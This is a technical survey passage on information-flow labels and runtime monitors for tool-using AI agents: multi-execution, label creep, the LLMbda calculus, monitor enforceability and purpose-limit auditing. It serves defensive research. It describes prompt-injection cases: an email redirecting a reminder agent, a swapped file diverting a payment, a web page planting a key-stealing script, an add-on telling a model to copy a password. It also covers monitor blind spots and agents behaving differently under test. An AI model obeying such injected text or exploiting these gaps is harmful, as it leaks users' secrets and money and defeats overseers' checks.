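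### Running one copy per label

This proof concerns individual programs, and the rules may accept a different program for the same task. *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) gives a method that preserves the behavior of secure programs without having to recognise them. The method runs one copy of the program for each label. Each copy receives the real inputs at or below its own label and default values for the rest, and the system releases only the outputs that carry exactly that copy's label. Public outputs cannot depend on secrets because they come only from the public copy, which never receives any. The secret copy receives every real input, but the system blocks its public outputs.

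If the program is secure, the public copy produces the right public outputs, because a secure program gives the same public outputs for the default value as for the real secret. Devriese and Piessens prove this for runs of deterministic programs that finish, provided that secrets do not affect whether the program finishes. This is consistent with undecidability, since the method changes what insecure programs do without determining whether a program is secure. In one of their examples, a script on a webmail page copies the text of the user's email into the address of an image that it requests from an outside site. Under multi-execution, the browser still requests the image, but the address contains a default value instead of the email text.

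One could also write the two copies as a single program. The public copy would contain no secrets and the secret copy would write only to secret variables, so both would pass the typing rules. If a secure program always finishes, a program that the type system accepts can therefore do the same task. So although type systems reject some secure programs, they rule out no tasks beyond those that noninterference already rules out. Developers do have to rewrite the rejected programs, and the new versions need more computation.

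Running a copy of the program for each label can take much more time and memory than a normal run. Devriese and Piessens ran JavaScript benchmarks with two labels on a two-core computer. Running the copies one after the other generally took at least twice as long as a normal run. Running them in parallel added between 2% and 25% to the time on most benchmarks and between 50% and 100% to the memory. The number of copies can also grow quickly. If labels record which of ten sources have influenced a value, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labels, although only those at which the program reads or writes need a copy.

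A method that is equally precise but needs less computation may not exist. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) proves that no efficient method that treats the program as a black box can enforce noninterference and leave every secure program unchanged, and conjectures that the same is true of all efficient methods. For an agent, each copy would need its own calls to the model. Since the model's replies are partly random, the copies might also disagree, and the secret copy could tell the client about an appointment that the public copy never booked.

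### Checking labels during the run

A monitor can instead track the labels while a single copy runs. *From dynamic to static and back* (Sabelfeld and Russo, 2009) shows that, with fixed labels, this gives the same guarantee as the typing rules and is more permissive. For example, the type system rejects a program that publishes a secret if some public setting is on and publishes the number 1 otherwise, but a monitor can let it run whenever the setting is off. Monitoring adds some overhead to every run and may stop a job halfway.

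The advantage disappears when labels can change while the program runs. Russo and Sabelfeld use the following program in their proof, where h is secret, and b and l start out public with the value 0.

1. If h = 1, then b := 1.
2. If b ≠ 1, then l := 1.
3. Output l publicly.

If h is 1, the program sets b to 1, skips the assignment in line 2 and outputs 0. If h is 0, it leaves b unchanged, sets l to 1 and outputs 1. The output therefore reveals h. A simple monitor misses the leak because it raises the label of b only when the program assigns to b. When h is 0, the program never makes that assignment, so the monitor treats line 2 as a harmless test on public data.

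Russo and Sabelfeld prove that a monitor must let some programs leak secrets if it observes only the instructions a program executes and never interferes with a program that the standard flow-sensitive type system accepts. If we delete only the assignment in line 2, the type system accepts the program, so the monitor must let it output 0 when h is 1. The original program executes the same instructions when h is 1, so the monitor must let it output 0 too. If we delete only the assignment in line 1, the type system also accepts the program, which outputs 1 when h is 0. The original executes the same instructions in that case, so the monitor must let it output 1. The monitor therefore lets the original program leak h.

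A sound monitor must either stop some programs that the type system accepts or examine the code in branches the program did not take. Russo and Sabelfeld build monitors that examine those branches, and these are sound and accept more programs than the type system does. This approach is hard to apply to an agent whose model picks each tool call, because there is no code to examine for what the model would have picked after reading a different email.

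In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found the same kind of leak in CaMeL, which tracks labels in plans written by a model. They also found that CaMeL restarts failed plans from outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether the checks block a plan can depend on a secret, so each restart can leak another bit. Termination-insensitive noninterference tolerates such a leak in one run, but an attacker who can trigger many runs could recover the whole secret.

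### Label creep

The usual agent loop has one conversation history, and the simplest way to track it is to give the whole history one label. Suppose a user writes "Remind Bob about tomorrow's meeting, then pay my rent", and the mail and payment tools accept only trusted arguments.

1. The history contains only the user's request, so its label is "trusted".
2. The agent opens Bob's last email to find the time of the meeting. The email is untrusted, so the label of the history becomes "untrusted".
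3. The agent writes the reminder. The model has the email in front of it, so the text is untrusted and the mail tool refuses it.
4. The agent requests the rent payment. The landlord and the amount have nothing to do with Bob, but the model chose them after reading the email, so the payment tool refuses them too.

Label creep happens because labels can only rise. Once the agent opens one email, that email taints every later action, until the agent can do nothing useful. The agent could have paid the rent if it had done so before opening the email.

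In a loop of this kind, the model receives the whole history each time it replies, so nobody can show that it ignored the email, even though the label can look like a false alarm. Garby and colleagues ran a similar agent on GPT-4o, asking it to send a meeting reminder. The recipient, subject and body were all labeled untrusted, although the reminder was correct. When the researchers added a few sentences to the email asking for a cancellation, the agent sent one.

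The obvious remedy is to label each value separately (fine-grained) instead of putting a single label on a whole computation (coarse-grained). Rajani and Garg showed that the two kinds of type system are equally expressive, by translating programs in each direction without changing what they do. Researchers had long believed that fine-grained systems could accept more programs. The coarse-grained system needs one special construct, toLabeled, which runs part of the program under a separate label and returns the result as a sealed, labelled value, so the label of the surrounding program does not rise. A programmer can recover the precision of individual labels by using toLabeled to divide the program into very small parts.

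In *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022), Vassena, Russo and colleagues proved the same equivalence for labels that the system tracks while the program runs, and checked the proofs by computer. The remaining differences are in the work each approach requires. Coarse-grained systems need fewer labels, but the programmer must divide the program well to avoid label creep. Fine-grained systems need more annotation, and their security proofs were 43% to 74% longer in this study.

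Labelling each message in a conversation separately would not allow the rent payment, because the model would still read all the messages together. The agent needs something like toLabeled. If the agent reads Bob's email in a separate conversation and brings back only a sealed value containing the time, the main history stays trusted and the payment can go ahead. The reminder still can't include the time unless the mail tool accepts untrusted text.

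### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues provide such a construct in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Its main operations on a conversation are:

- @e sends e to the model as the next prompt and returns the reply, which can be data or code to run.
- fork e runs e in a temporary copy of the conversation, then restores the original.
- clear empties the conversation.

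Every value has a label, and the label of a conversation is the join of the labels of everything sent in it. Replies inherit this label, and if a reply is code, so does everything the code computes. The language also blocks any message to a public conversation after a test on a secret, even when the message would be harmless. It therefore has the first of the two drawbacks in Russo and Sabelfeld's theorem, but does not have to examine branches that the program did not take.

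Dual-model designs separate a planner from a quarantined model as a fixed part of the architecture. In LLMbda, a programmer can get the same separation by writing `fork (clear; @prompt)`, where the prompt contains an untrusted email. The model reads the email in an empty conversation, which the program then discards. The planner's history stays trusted, and the answer comes back with an untrusted label that the tools can check. The noninterference theorem covers every program in the language, so this one needs no separate proof, and neither do agents that separate their conversations in other ways or write new code as they run.

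Because a model's replies are random, the theorem is about probabilities. Take two starting states that differ only in data hidden from some observer. For integrity, the hidden data would be the untrusted text, and the observer would see only results labelled "trusted". Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities, from the two starting states, that the program finishes with visible result q. These may sum to less than 1, because some runs never finish or stop at a failed check. The theorem says that there is a single function ω, with total at most 1, such that

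μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q.

If the program always finishes from both states, μ and ν each sum to 1, so both must equal ω and the hidden data have no effect on what the observer sees. Otherwise, the hidden data can have a limited effect. Garby and colleagues measure this effect as half the sum of |μ(q) − ν(q)| over all visible results q, and prove that it is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If 4% of runs fail to finish from one state and 2% from the other, the effect is at most 0.03.

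Garby and colleagues construct ω by defining a second way of running programs, which skips any computation that depends on hidden data and returns an empty value instead. The remaining computation is the same for both starting states. Skipping can only make a program more likely to finish, so the resulting probabilities are at least as large as μ and ν. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, and the theorems describe the same program that runs the agents.

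### Endorsement and its price

Some tasks have to put an untrusted value in a protected place, which requires endorsing it. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of n fixed categories, and the agent endorses the category so it can be the subject line of a reply. An attacker who controls the email can convey at most log₂ n bits through the subject. The program has to endorse a copy of the value first, then check the copy and use it only if it is one of the n categories. If the program checked the untrusted value first, the check would raise pc to "untrusted" and the endorsement would have no effect.

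For the same reason, code that a model writes after reading an attacker's text cannot endorse that text, as long as the text still carries its untrusted label. Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsing untrusted data as trusted, however freely an agent does it, cannot weaken the confidentiality of its secrets. The same proof shows that declassifying (releasing) a secret does not weaken integrity. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* develops a version of multi-execution that allows declassification.

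To test the language, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori and ran it on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo. Randori first practises on invented data, where mistakes cannot taint anything. It then writes its final plan, including any endorsements, before it sees real untrusted data. Without attacks, Randori completed 75% of its runs with GPT-5.2, 75% with Qwen3.7-plus and 65% with MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL completed 37.5% with its policy checks on.

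Without endorsement, Randori's score fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5. With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so the scores alone are weak evidence that endorsement matters. But three of the tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, and no rewriting of the program can make these data-dependent tasks work without endorsement.

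The researchers also ran each task with nine attacks, three times on each of the three models, for a total of 1,296 runs. The attack succeeded in only two runs. This result somewhat overstates the labels' effect, because in 873 of the runs the attack needed tool calls or file reads that the agent's plan would never contain. The labels mattered mainly in the other 423 runs, where the success rate was still only about 0.5%.

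Both successes came from the same attack on the same task, with GPT-5.2. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan endorsed the details in the file, so the money went to the attacker. Without endorsement, both the attack and the task fail. Endorsing only account numbers from a fixed list would block payments to an unknown attacker, but also to every new payee.

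## Monitors that allow or block each action

Tracking labels through an agent takes a lot of work, and many developers instead write rules for the agent's actions, such as a spending limit. A monitor between the agent and its tools checks each proposed action against these rules. The monitor can work without access to the model's history or reasoning. The rules it can enforce depend mainly on when it must decide and whether it can delay or undo an action.

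### Monitors that can only stop a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. It proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, using three conditions that follow from how the monitors work.

1. The monitor observes one run, so each run must obey or break the rule on its own. This excludes noninterference and other rules that compare runs.
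2. The monitor does not know what the program will do next. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor must stop it, even if a later action would have put things right, because the program might end before taking that action. Every continuation of a forbidden run must therefore be forbidden too.
3. The monitor can only reject a run after finitely many steps, so every violation must show up at some finite point.

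Together, these conditions mean that every violation has a finite opening that no continuation can repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

The monitor enforces such a rule by running a small automaton alongside the program. For "send nothing after reading a file", the automaton has two states. It starts in the first, where it allows everything. A file read moves it to the second, where it allows everything except sending. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the automaton must recognise them all.

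In another of his examples, a customer pays a seller for a service. The monitor can block everything the seller does except providing the service, but the seller can still choose not to act. A rule that guarantees the service is not a safety property, so the monitor cannot enforce it.

Monitors cannot enforce even some safety properties. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a file is a safety property, since a violation cannot be undone once the ten seconds are over. The monitor cannot enforce this rule because stopping the program does not stop the clock. If the limit were ten program steps, the monitor could prevent a violation by stopping the program in time.

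### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, asked what monitors could enforce if they could do more than terminate the program. They require a monitor to be sound and transparent. It is sound if the actions that take effect always obey the rule, whatever the program attempts. It is transparent if it preserves every run that already obeys the rule. Without transparency, a monitor that blocked every action would count as enforcing most rules.

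A stronger monitor, the edit automaton, can suppress actions and insert others. It can therefore make an action appear to the program to have happened, keep it in a queue, and carry it out later. For example, a rule might require any program that acts to eventually write an audit entry. This rule is not a safety property, but an edit automaton can enforce it by queueing every action until the program writes the entry, then releasing the queue in order. If the program never writes the entry, none of the actions takes effect.

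This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes satisfy it, and the monitor can empty its queue at each of these points. Every safety property is a renewal property, but the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not. A program could eventually close every file but always open a new one before closing the previous one. Some file would then always be open, so the monitor would never release anything.

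Queueing also requires that the program can continue without the action's real result. For example, a monitor cannot wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) therefore distinguishes between actions that a monitor can both block and insert, only block, only insert, or only observe. It classes sending an email as an action the monitor can block but not insert. In its model, the monitor can queue a stretch of a run only if it can both block and insert every action in that stretch.

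### Checks that finish in time

A monitor is also a program, so it must be able to work out whether the run so far obeys the rule. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) proves that the safety properties a monitor can check in this way correspond to the rules for which some algorithm eventually detects every program that could break them. The algorithm may run forever on a safe program. Earlier work had treated this as the exact class of enforceable rules, but the paper shows that the class includes rules a monitor cannot enforce.

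Sometimes a monitor cannot enforce a rule because its own response would break that rule. For example, a monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce a rule that programs must never terminate.

The other reason is that a monitor may detect a violation too late to prevent it. Suppose a service lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. Once the program announces that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another program. The rule is that no program may make this announcement if it might use the resource again. A monitor can easily detect a program that uses the resource after its announcement, but by then two programs may be using it at once. To block the announcement in time, the monitor would have to predict the program's future behavior, which is as hard as the halting problem. The same difficulty arises when an agent reads a password and later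 reports that it no longer needs the password.

Hamlen and colleagues therefore also require that the monitor's checks can be built into the program so that the combined program obeys the rule. This means the monitor's interventions must obey it too.

### Ray's theorem for agents

Ray adapts this theory to agents that call tools. When the monitor blocks an action, the run continues and the agent can propose another. Actions carry data, such as recipients and amounts, which can take an unlimited number of values. Once the monitor allows an action, nobody can undo it. The theorem assumes that the monitor's facts are correct. Ray separately treats fallible judgements, such as whether an email contains personal data.

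Soundness has the same meaning as before, but transparency is stricter. If the agent's proposals obey the rule, the monitor must let each one through unchanged as soon as the agent makes it, so the monitor cannot queue them.

Ray's monitor is an automaton with finitely many states, some memory for data values, and counters, including separate ones for each recipient. A finite run is a good prefix if it can still continue in a way that obeys the rule. Theorem 1 states that a rule permitting at least one run has a sound and transparent monitor of this kind exactly when the rule is a safety property and an automaton of this kind recognises the rule's good prefixes.

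To prove one direction, we build the monitor from the automaton. The monitor allows a proposed action if adding it to the run so far gives a good prefix. Otherwise, it blocks the action and leaves the automaton's state unchanged. The allowed actions therefore always form a good prefix, so the monitor is sound. If the agent's proposed run obeys the rule, every prefix of that run is good, so the monitor never blocks anything.

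For the other direction, suppose that a monitor is sound and transparent but the rule is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden run x such that every finite opening of x is also the opening of some permitted run. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of x one by one. At each step, the monitor has the same history and proposal as in some permitted run, where transparency requires it to allow the action, so it must allow the action in x too. By induction it allows all of x, which contradicts soundness. The argument is the same as the one about Jane's email, except that the missing information is the future instead of the email.

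The rule must therefore be a safety property, and we can build the automaton from the monitor. The automaton runs the monitor on any finite sequence of actions and rejects the sequence if the monitor blocks or changes an action. Transparency guarantees that the automaton accepts every good prefix, and soundness guarantees that it rejects every other sequence. Ray also shows that monitors cannot enforce rules that are not safety properties, even if they can make random choices or replace one action with another.

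Ray's definition of soundness contains a slip. It requires only that the run never reach a point from which the rule can no longer be obeyed. Taken literally, this would make a monitor that allows every action sound for any rule that has no such point. The proof needs the definition used here, which requires the run itself to obey the rule.

### A daily cap and a revocation

Ray's email assistant can also transfer money. One rule caps how much it may transfer to each recipient per day. The monitor keeps a counter for each recipient on each day, and allows a transfer if the counter plus the new amount stays within the cap.

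Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant proposes to send Ana $300, then $150, then $100. The monitor allows the first two transfers, which bring Ana's counter to $450, and blocks the third. It would still allow another $50 to Ana and $100 to Ben, who has a separate counter. Both counters reset the next day. The date must come from a trusted clock, or the assistant could reset them early by giving a false date. The rule does not limit the total across recipients, so an attacker with ten accounts could receive $5,000 a day. A single counter for all transfers would limit that total.

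Another rule forbids the assistant from sending anything after the user revokes its access. The monitor needs only a flag, which it sets when that happens, and it then blocks every later message.

Both guarantees hold even if an attacker controls the model completely, because soundness covers every possible sequence of proposals. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for monitors that allow or deny actions. The proof assumes nothing about the model's behavior, only that every action passes through the monitor and that the monitor identifies each action correctly. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces rules about whole sequences of tool calls by turning each decision into a query for a solver, which checks whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once.

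### Payments that need a later confirmation

Suppose the rule is that the assistant must eventually follow every payment with a confirmation. Ray's Proposition 1 states that an edit automaton can enforce this rule but a monitor that must allow or block each action at once cannot. When the assistant proposes a payment, the monitor cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it blocks the payment, it is not transparent, because the assistant might have gone on to confirm. If it allows the payment and the assistant never confirms, the rule is broken and nobody can take the payment back. An edit automaton queues the payment until the assistant proposes the confirmation, then releases both.

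A developer could instead require the confirmation to come first. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, because an unconfirmed payment violates it immediately. Temporal logics can express such rules, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether one of these logics, with the existing monitor MonPoly, can detect harmful sequences of tool calls. But the reversed rule excludes tasks where the confirmation cannot exist before the payment, such as when it is a receipt that quotes the bank's reference number.

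Once a payment has gone through, the developer could also block every action except sending the confirmation. The assistant might then do nothing, as with Schneider's seller. If the developer controls the payment tool, having the tool send the receipt itself would avoid the problem.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measured how much blocking helps when an agent must also remember to act. The agents worked through a project plan in which some steps depended on others and the user cancelled or repeated steps along the way. With only the transcript to go on, and without reasoning before each turn, Qwen3-235B made no mistakes in 38% of the projects. This rose to 84% when a separate program told it the status of the requested step at each turn, and to 98% when the program also blocked actions that violated the plan. Blocking therefore added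 14 points, but it could not make the agent carry out a step it had left out.

How well blocking works also depends on the accuracy of the facts it relies on. In a benchmark where the agent had to recognise from free text when to act, a smaller model scored lower when the program's judgement was enforced than when it had only the transcript. But on airline tasks, a gate that enforced the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. The gate made no difference to the smaller model, which rarely broke the policy.

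### Postponing the decision

Ray's impossibility result depends on the monitor having to decide at the moment the agent proposes the payment. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) moves the decision to the moment when an action would become irreversible. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, and the monitor checks files and network requests at the machine's boundary. The operator's policy settles most actions, and the monitor holds the rest while the agent continues. A language model or a person then releases or refuses each held action.

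How the monitor holds an action depends on its type:

- It applies a change to a file to a private copy, which it can later keep or discard.
- It delays a network request that would only report success, and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
- It must decide at once about a request whose real answer the agent needs.

In one example, a web page persuades a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its work. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so the monitor holds the change. When the agent saves its work, the script tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks this, and the attempt gives the judge evidence for discarding the script.

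If the payment tool returned only "done", a monitor of this type could enforce the confirmation rule by holding the payment until the assistant proposed the confirmation. But if the confirmation had to include the bank's reference number, the assistant could not write it until the payment had gone through, and the monitor would face the same problem as Ray.

On AgentDojo, KAIROS reduced the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, compared with 82.7% for the undefended agent. When the monitor instead refused everything the policy could not settle, the agent completed only 42.7%, and attacks succeeded about as often as with deferral. The comparison does not separate the benefit of waiting from the benefit of having a judge. The judge can also be wrong, so Hempel and colleagues guarantee only that nothing takes effect until the monitor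 releases it.

### Whether a set of rules can ever block anything

A company may collect rules from several departments, and a mistake in one rule could mean that it never applies, leaving the company without a protection it believes it has. An automatic check for rules that can never block anything would catch such mistakes, but Ray proves that whether a rule can ever block anything is undecidable for rules with two counters that can go up and down.

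The proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose instructions can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it unless it is zero, or halt. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts. For any such machine, we can write a rule whose automaton executes one instruction each time the agent takes an action called "tick". The rule forbids the tick that would make the machine halt. Another action, "safe", switches the rule off permanently, so the rule always permits some run. The rule can block something exactly when the machine halts, so a check that was always right could decide whether any such machine halts.

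The monitor can still easily enforce this rule, because it only has to execute one instruction per tick. But the company can no longer find out in advance whether the rule does anything.

In the restricted class that an algorithm can check, counters only go up, and each test compares one counter, with or without the proposed amount added, to a fixed number. Rules about individual recipients must treat each recipient separately. Besides spending caps and revocation, the class covers rate limits and requiring login before access.

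Two simplifications make the check possible. First, if a rule never compares a counter to anything above 500, 501 and 5 million have the same effect, so the algorithm can treat all values above 500 as one value. Second, if a run violates a cap for one recipient, it still does after we delete every action that concerns other recipients. The algorithm therefore needs to consider only one recipient, however many the agent might pay.

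The check is in PSPACE, so it needs only modest memory but may take a long time. For example, three shared counters with limits of 1,000 have about a billion combinations of values, but any one combination fits in 30 bits.

Without the ban on comparing counters with each other, the check may become impossible. One counter could record additions and another subtractions, so testing whether they are equal would test whether their difference is zero. Two such pairs can simulate a two-counter machine, even though none of the four counters ever goes down. "Total refunds may not exceed total payments" is a comparison of this kind. It causes no problem as a single rule, but there is no general check for a language that lets users combine such comparisons freely.

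Designers of policy languages can often avoid the problem by expressing a rule differently. For a daily cap, the monitor can start a new counter each day instead of resetting one at midnight. Refunds that restore part of a capped allowance require a counter that goes down, but if the allowance always stays between zero and the cap, an algorithm can try all of its finitely many values. Designers can still offer enforcement for rules that need counters that can rise and fall without limit, but users will have to rely on testing to find which of those rules never apply.

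## Purpose limits and why watching one run is not enough

A spending cap limits what an agent does, but users may also want to limit what it uses information for. Pandey and colleagues consider a scheduling assistant whose user asks it to schedule a team meeting and allows it to share when the user is free or busy. The assistant can read the whole calendar, including why each slot is busy, but its proposals must not depend on those reasons.

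Suppose the user is busy at 9 and free at 10 and 11. The assistant offers 10 if the 9 o'clock appointment is an ordinary meeting, and 11 if it is a confidential interview. Both offers are accurate, and the assistant is allowed to read the calendar, work out the free slots and send a proposal. But a colleague who knew this pattern could infer the interview from an offer of 11.

### The purpose rule

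For a run t, let low(t) be the public inputs, such as the request and its declared purpose. Let hi(t) be the private context, here the full calendar, and obs(t) what the agent discloses. The policy supplies two functions. D extracts the authorised view of the context, which here is whether each slot is free. α extracts the parts of a disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient. A system with a set S of possible runs obeys the purpose rule if, for every t and t′ in S,

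if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Two runs that agree on the public inputs and the authorised view must therefore disclose the same things. The assistant above breaks the rule because its two runs share a free/busy view but offer different slots. If D revealed nothing, the rule would be noninterference for the whole calendar.

The basic result also holds for this rule. If we ignore computability, a deterministic agent that obeys the rule can do a task exactly when, for each public input and authorised view, a single disclosure is acceptable whatever else the context contains. "Offer any free slot" meets this condition. "Offer my first free slot, but keep the hour after an interview clear" does not, because the right answer is 10 if the hour before is a meeting and 11 if it is an interview. To allow this task, the user would have to let the offers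 depend on which slots are interviews, which widens D.

### Why a single run never breaks the rule

Suppose a system has only one possible run, t. We can compare t only with itself, and a run always discloses the same things as itself, so the system obeys the rule.

A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of the rule. If it flagged some run t, it would also flag t in the system whose only run is t. That system obeys the rule, so the flag would be a false alarm. Since t could be any run, the monitor cannot flag any run. The proof does not depend on how the monitor decides, so a more capable model or a fuller log of the run would not help. Schneider's theorem already implied that such a monitor cannot enforce the rule, but not that it must miss every violation.

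The problem doesn't depend on the system having only one run. A real assistant has to handle many calendars, and as with Jane's email, an offer of 11 looks the same whether or not the hidden reason influenced it.

The monitor could do better if it knew what the assistant would have done with a different calendar. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) combines observed runs with an analysis of the program to get this kind of information. With a language model, the practical way to get it is usually to run the model again with a different calendar.

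### When the rule requires a comparison

Pandey and colleagues also prove that if, and only if, two conceivable runs agree on the public inputs and the authorised view but differ in what they disclose, no rule about individual runs can replace the purpose rule. If no such pair exists, every system obeys the purpose rule and there is nothing to monitor.

If there is such a pair, no rule about individual runs can be equivalent to the purpose rule. A system whose only run is *a* obeys the purpose rule, so an equivalent rule would have to permit *a*, and for the same reason *b*. It would then also permit a system that can produce both, even though that system breaks the purpose rule.

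When other rules apply too, a and b must both satisfy them. Designers can therefore avoid the problem by adding rules, for example by requiring the assistant to always offer the earliest free slot in a fixed format. The free/busy view then determines the whole disclosure, so a monitor that sees this view can check each run separately. The problem arises only because the assistant is otherwise free to choose among acceptable offers.

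### Agents that choose at random

An assistant that tosses a coin to choose between 10 and 11 breaks the purpose rule as written, although the coin reveals nothing about the calendar. For agents with random outputs, Pandey and colleagues therefore instead require the disclosure to be statistically independent of the rest of the context, given the public inputs and the authorised view.

One run cannot settle whether an agent meets this requirement. An offer of 11 could come from the assistant that tosses a coin or from one that offers 11 only after interviews. Comparing runs helps but no longer gives proof. Suppose an auditor runs the assistant ten times with a meeting at 9 and ten times with an interview, and it always offers 10 after the meeting and 11 after the interview. A fair coin would produce this pattern about once in a million such tests. More runs can make chance a less likely explanation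 but cannot rule it out.

Small leaks take many runs to find. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) proves that the number of runs needed in each group grows as 1/ε², where ε is the difference between the two groups' probabilities. If the assistant offers 11 after 50% of meetings and 60% of interviews, a standard test needs about 530 runs in each group to keep the false positive and false negative rates at 5% each. If it offers 11 after 55% of interviews instead, the test needs about 2,150 runs in each group.

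Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, prove that interference is equivalent to a causal effect of the private inputs on the public outputs. An auditor can therefore test for interference as in a drug trial, by assigning the private inputs at random and checking whether the outputs differ. They developed this approach to study how Google uses data about its visitors, where the researcher cannot reset the system between trials, but an auditor can usually restart an agent from the same state.

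### Comparing runs or accepting false alarms

The operator could compare runs during use by running the assistant again on a calendar with the same free slots but different reasons for the busy times, and releasing the proposal only if both runs agree. Clarkson and Schneider show that the two copies can be treated as one larger system, and that a rule comparing their runs is an ordinary safety property of that system. This at least doubles the computation, and the second run needs simulated tools so that it doesn't send a second email. Two runs may also agree when a third would have differed. Stucki and colleagues point out that a monitor that collects runs may find a violation but can never confirm compliance, because there could always be a possible run it hasn't seen.

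Auditing the agent offline avoids the delay, but Xu warns that a system that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Reading an add-on's code before installing it is not a reliable substitute. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two email add-ons with identical code but different written instructions. One instructs the model to fill in a fixed template, and the other instructs it to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who has the same evidence for both and must never approve a leak has to keep both under supervision.

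The alternative is to accept false alarms. The strictest monitor would block all disclosures once the agent had read anything outside the authorised view. The scheduling assistant starts by reading the full calendar, so this monitor would never let it send a proposal.

Less drastic monitors are possible if leaks tend to look unusual. Xu measures a monitor by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean runs it allows. For a monitor that sees one run, this is at most 1/2 + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between clean and leaking runs. TV is 0 if the two kinds of run look exactly alike and 1 if they never look alike. An offer of 11 looks the same whatever prompted it. But if an assistant gives a blood type when asked for a delivery address, one run is enough to suspect that something has gone wrong.

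Operators can also prevent violations without detecting them, by having the agent write each disclosure from the authorised view alone. Pandey and colleagues compare this to secure multi-execution. It requires an extra run but rules out no tasks beyond those the purpose rule already excludes, since an agent that obeys the rule could not have used the unauthorised facts anyway. This looks like the best option for the scheduling assistant, because calendar software can often supply free and busy times on their own. Separating authorised from unauthorised facts is harder when an email mixes them.

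### Judges shown one run or two

Pandey and colleagues gave nine language models the two runs from the scheduling example, one step at a time. They used ten variants with different slots, reasons and wording, and repeated each three times. Eight of the models never blocked a step. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked at least one step in 3 of its 30 trials, compared with 1 of 30 when the assistant offered the same slot in both runs. All nine models blocked an obvious leak, an injected request to forward data outside, in all 30 trials, so they were not simply lenient.

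When given both runs together, eight models detected the violation every time, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17 of 30 trials. The published counts don't include pairs of runs that disclosed the same slot, so they don't measure how often the models would have raised a false alarm.

Xu's experiments do count false alarms. The models had to decide whether an assistant had given one customer another customer's data, in cases where a single run contained no clue. When asked to imagine a second run and compare it with the first, they averaged 50.4%, no better than chance. Giving them a real second run raised the average to 65.8%, and adding an explicit rule for comparing the two runs raised it to 90.0%.

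Pandey and colleagues also surveyed six guardrails, including CaMeL and FIDES. They judged each by the strongest monitoring its published design supports, without running it. Of eight kinds of failure, human approval of each tool call covered none, CaMeL covered five, and two label-tracking systems, FIDES and SAFEFLOW, covered seven each. All six guardrails missed violations of the purpose rule. The theorem already implies this for any design that watches one run and raises no false alarms, so the survey's new finding is that none of the six compares runs.

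### Failures that one run does reveal

An agent can also exceed its authority through a series of actions that are each permitted. In another calendar task, the user consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was acceptable by itself. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every failure and blocked nothing in 120 control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

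A limit on total disclosure is a safety property, like a spending cap, so these 22 failures do not violate the purpose rule. Pandey and colleagues also show that single-run monitors with enough information can check whether actions stay within the user's task, whether outputs come from forbidden sources, and whether delegated authority is still valid.

### Whether agents leak in this way

The theorem does not establish how often agents break the purpose rule. Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no failures in any of three tests. The agent refused an injected instruction to forward data in all 10 trials of the first test and stayed within the limits of a narrow consent in all 10 trials of the second. In the third, which had 80 scheduling trials, they kept the free/busy view fixed and varied only the hidden reason, and the agent offered the same slots in both conditions.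 With 95% confidence, they put the failure rate below 26% for each of the first two tests and below 3.7% for the third.

Other agents have done worse when the available choices matched the secret more closely. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents built on six models. For example, an agent might learn on one website that its user belongs to a trade union, then register the user for an event on another, either through the union or without naming any organisation. The user had told it not to reveal personal details. Across 20 such scenarios, agents that had learned a secret chose the option that matched it in 61.1% of sessions. A single matching choice could reflect a fixed preference, so the researchers also ran sessions in which the agent had not learned the secret.

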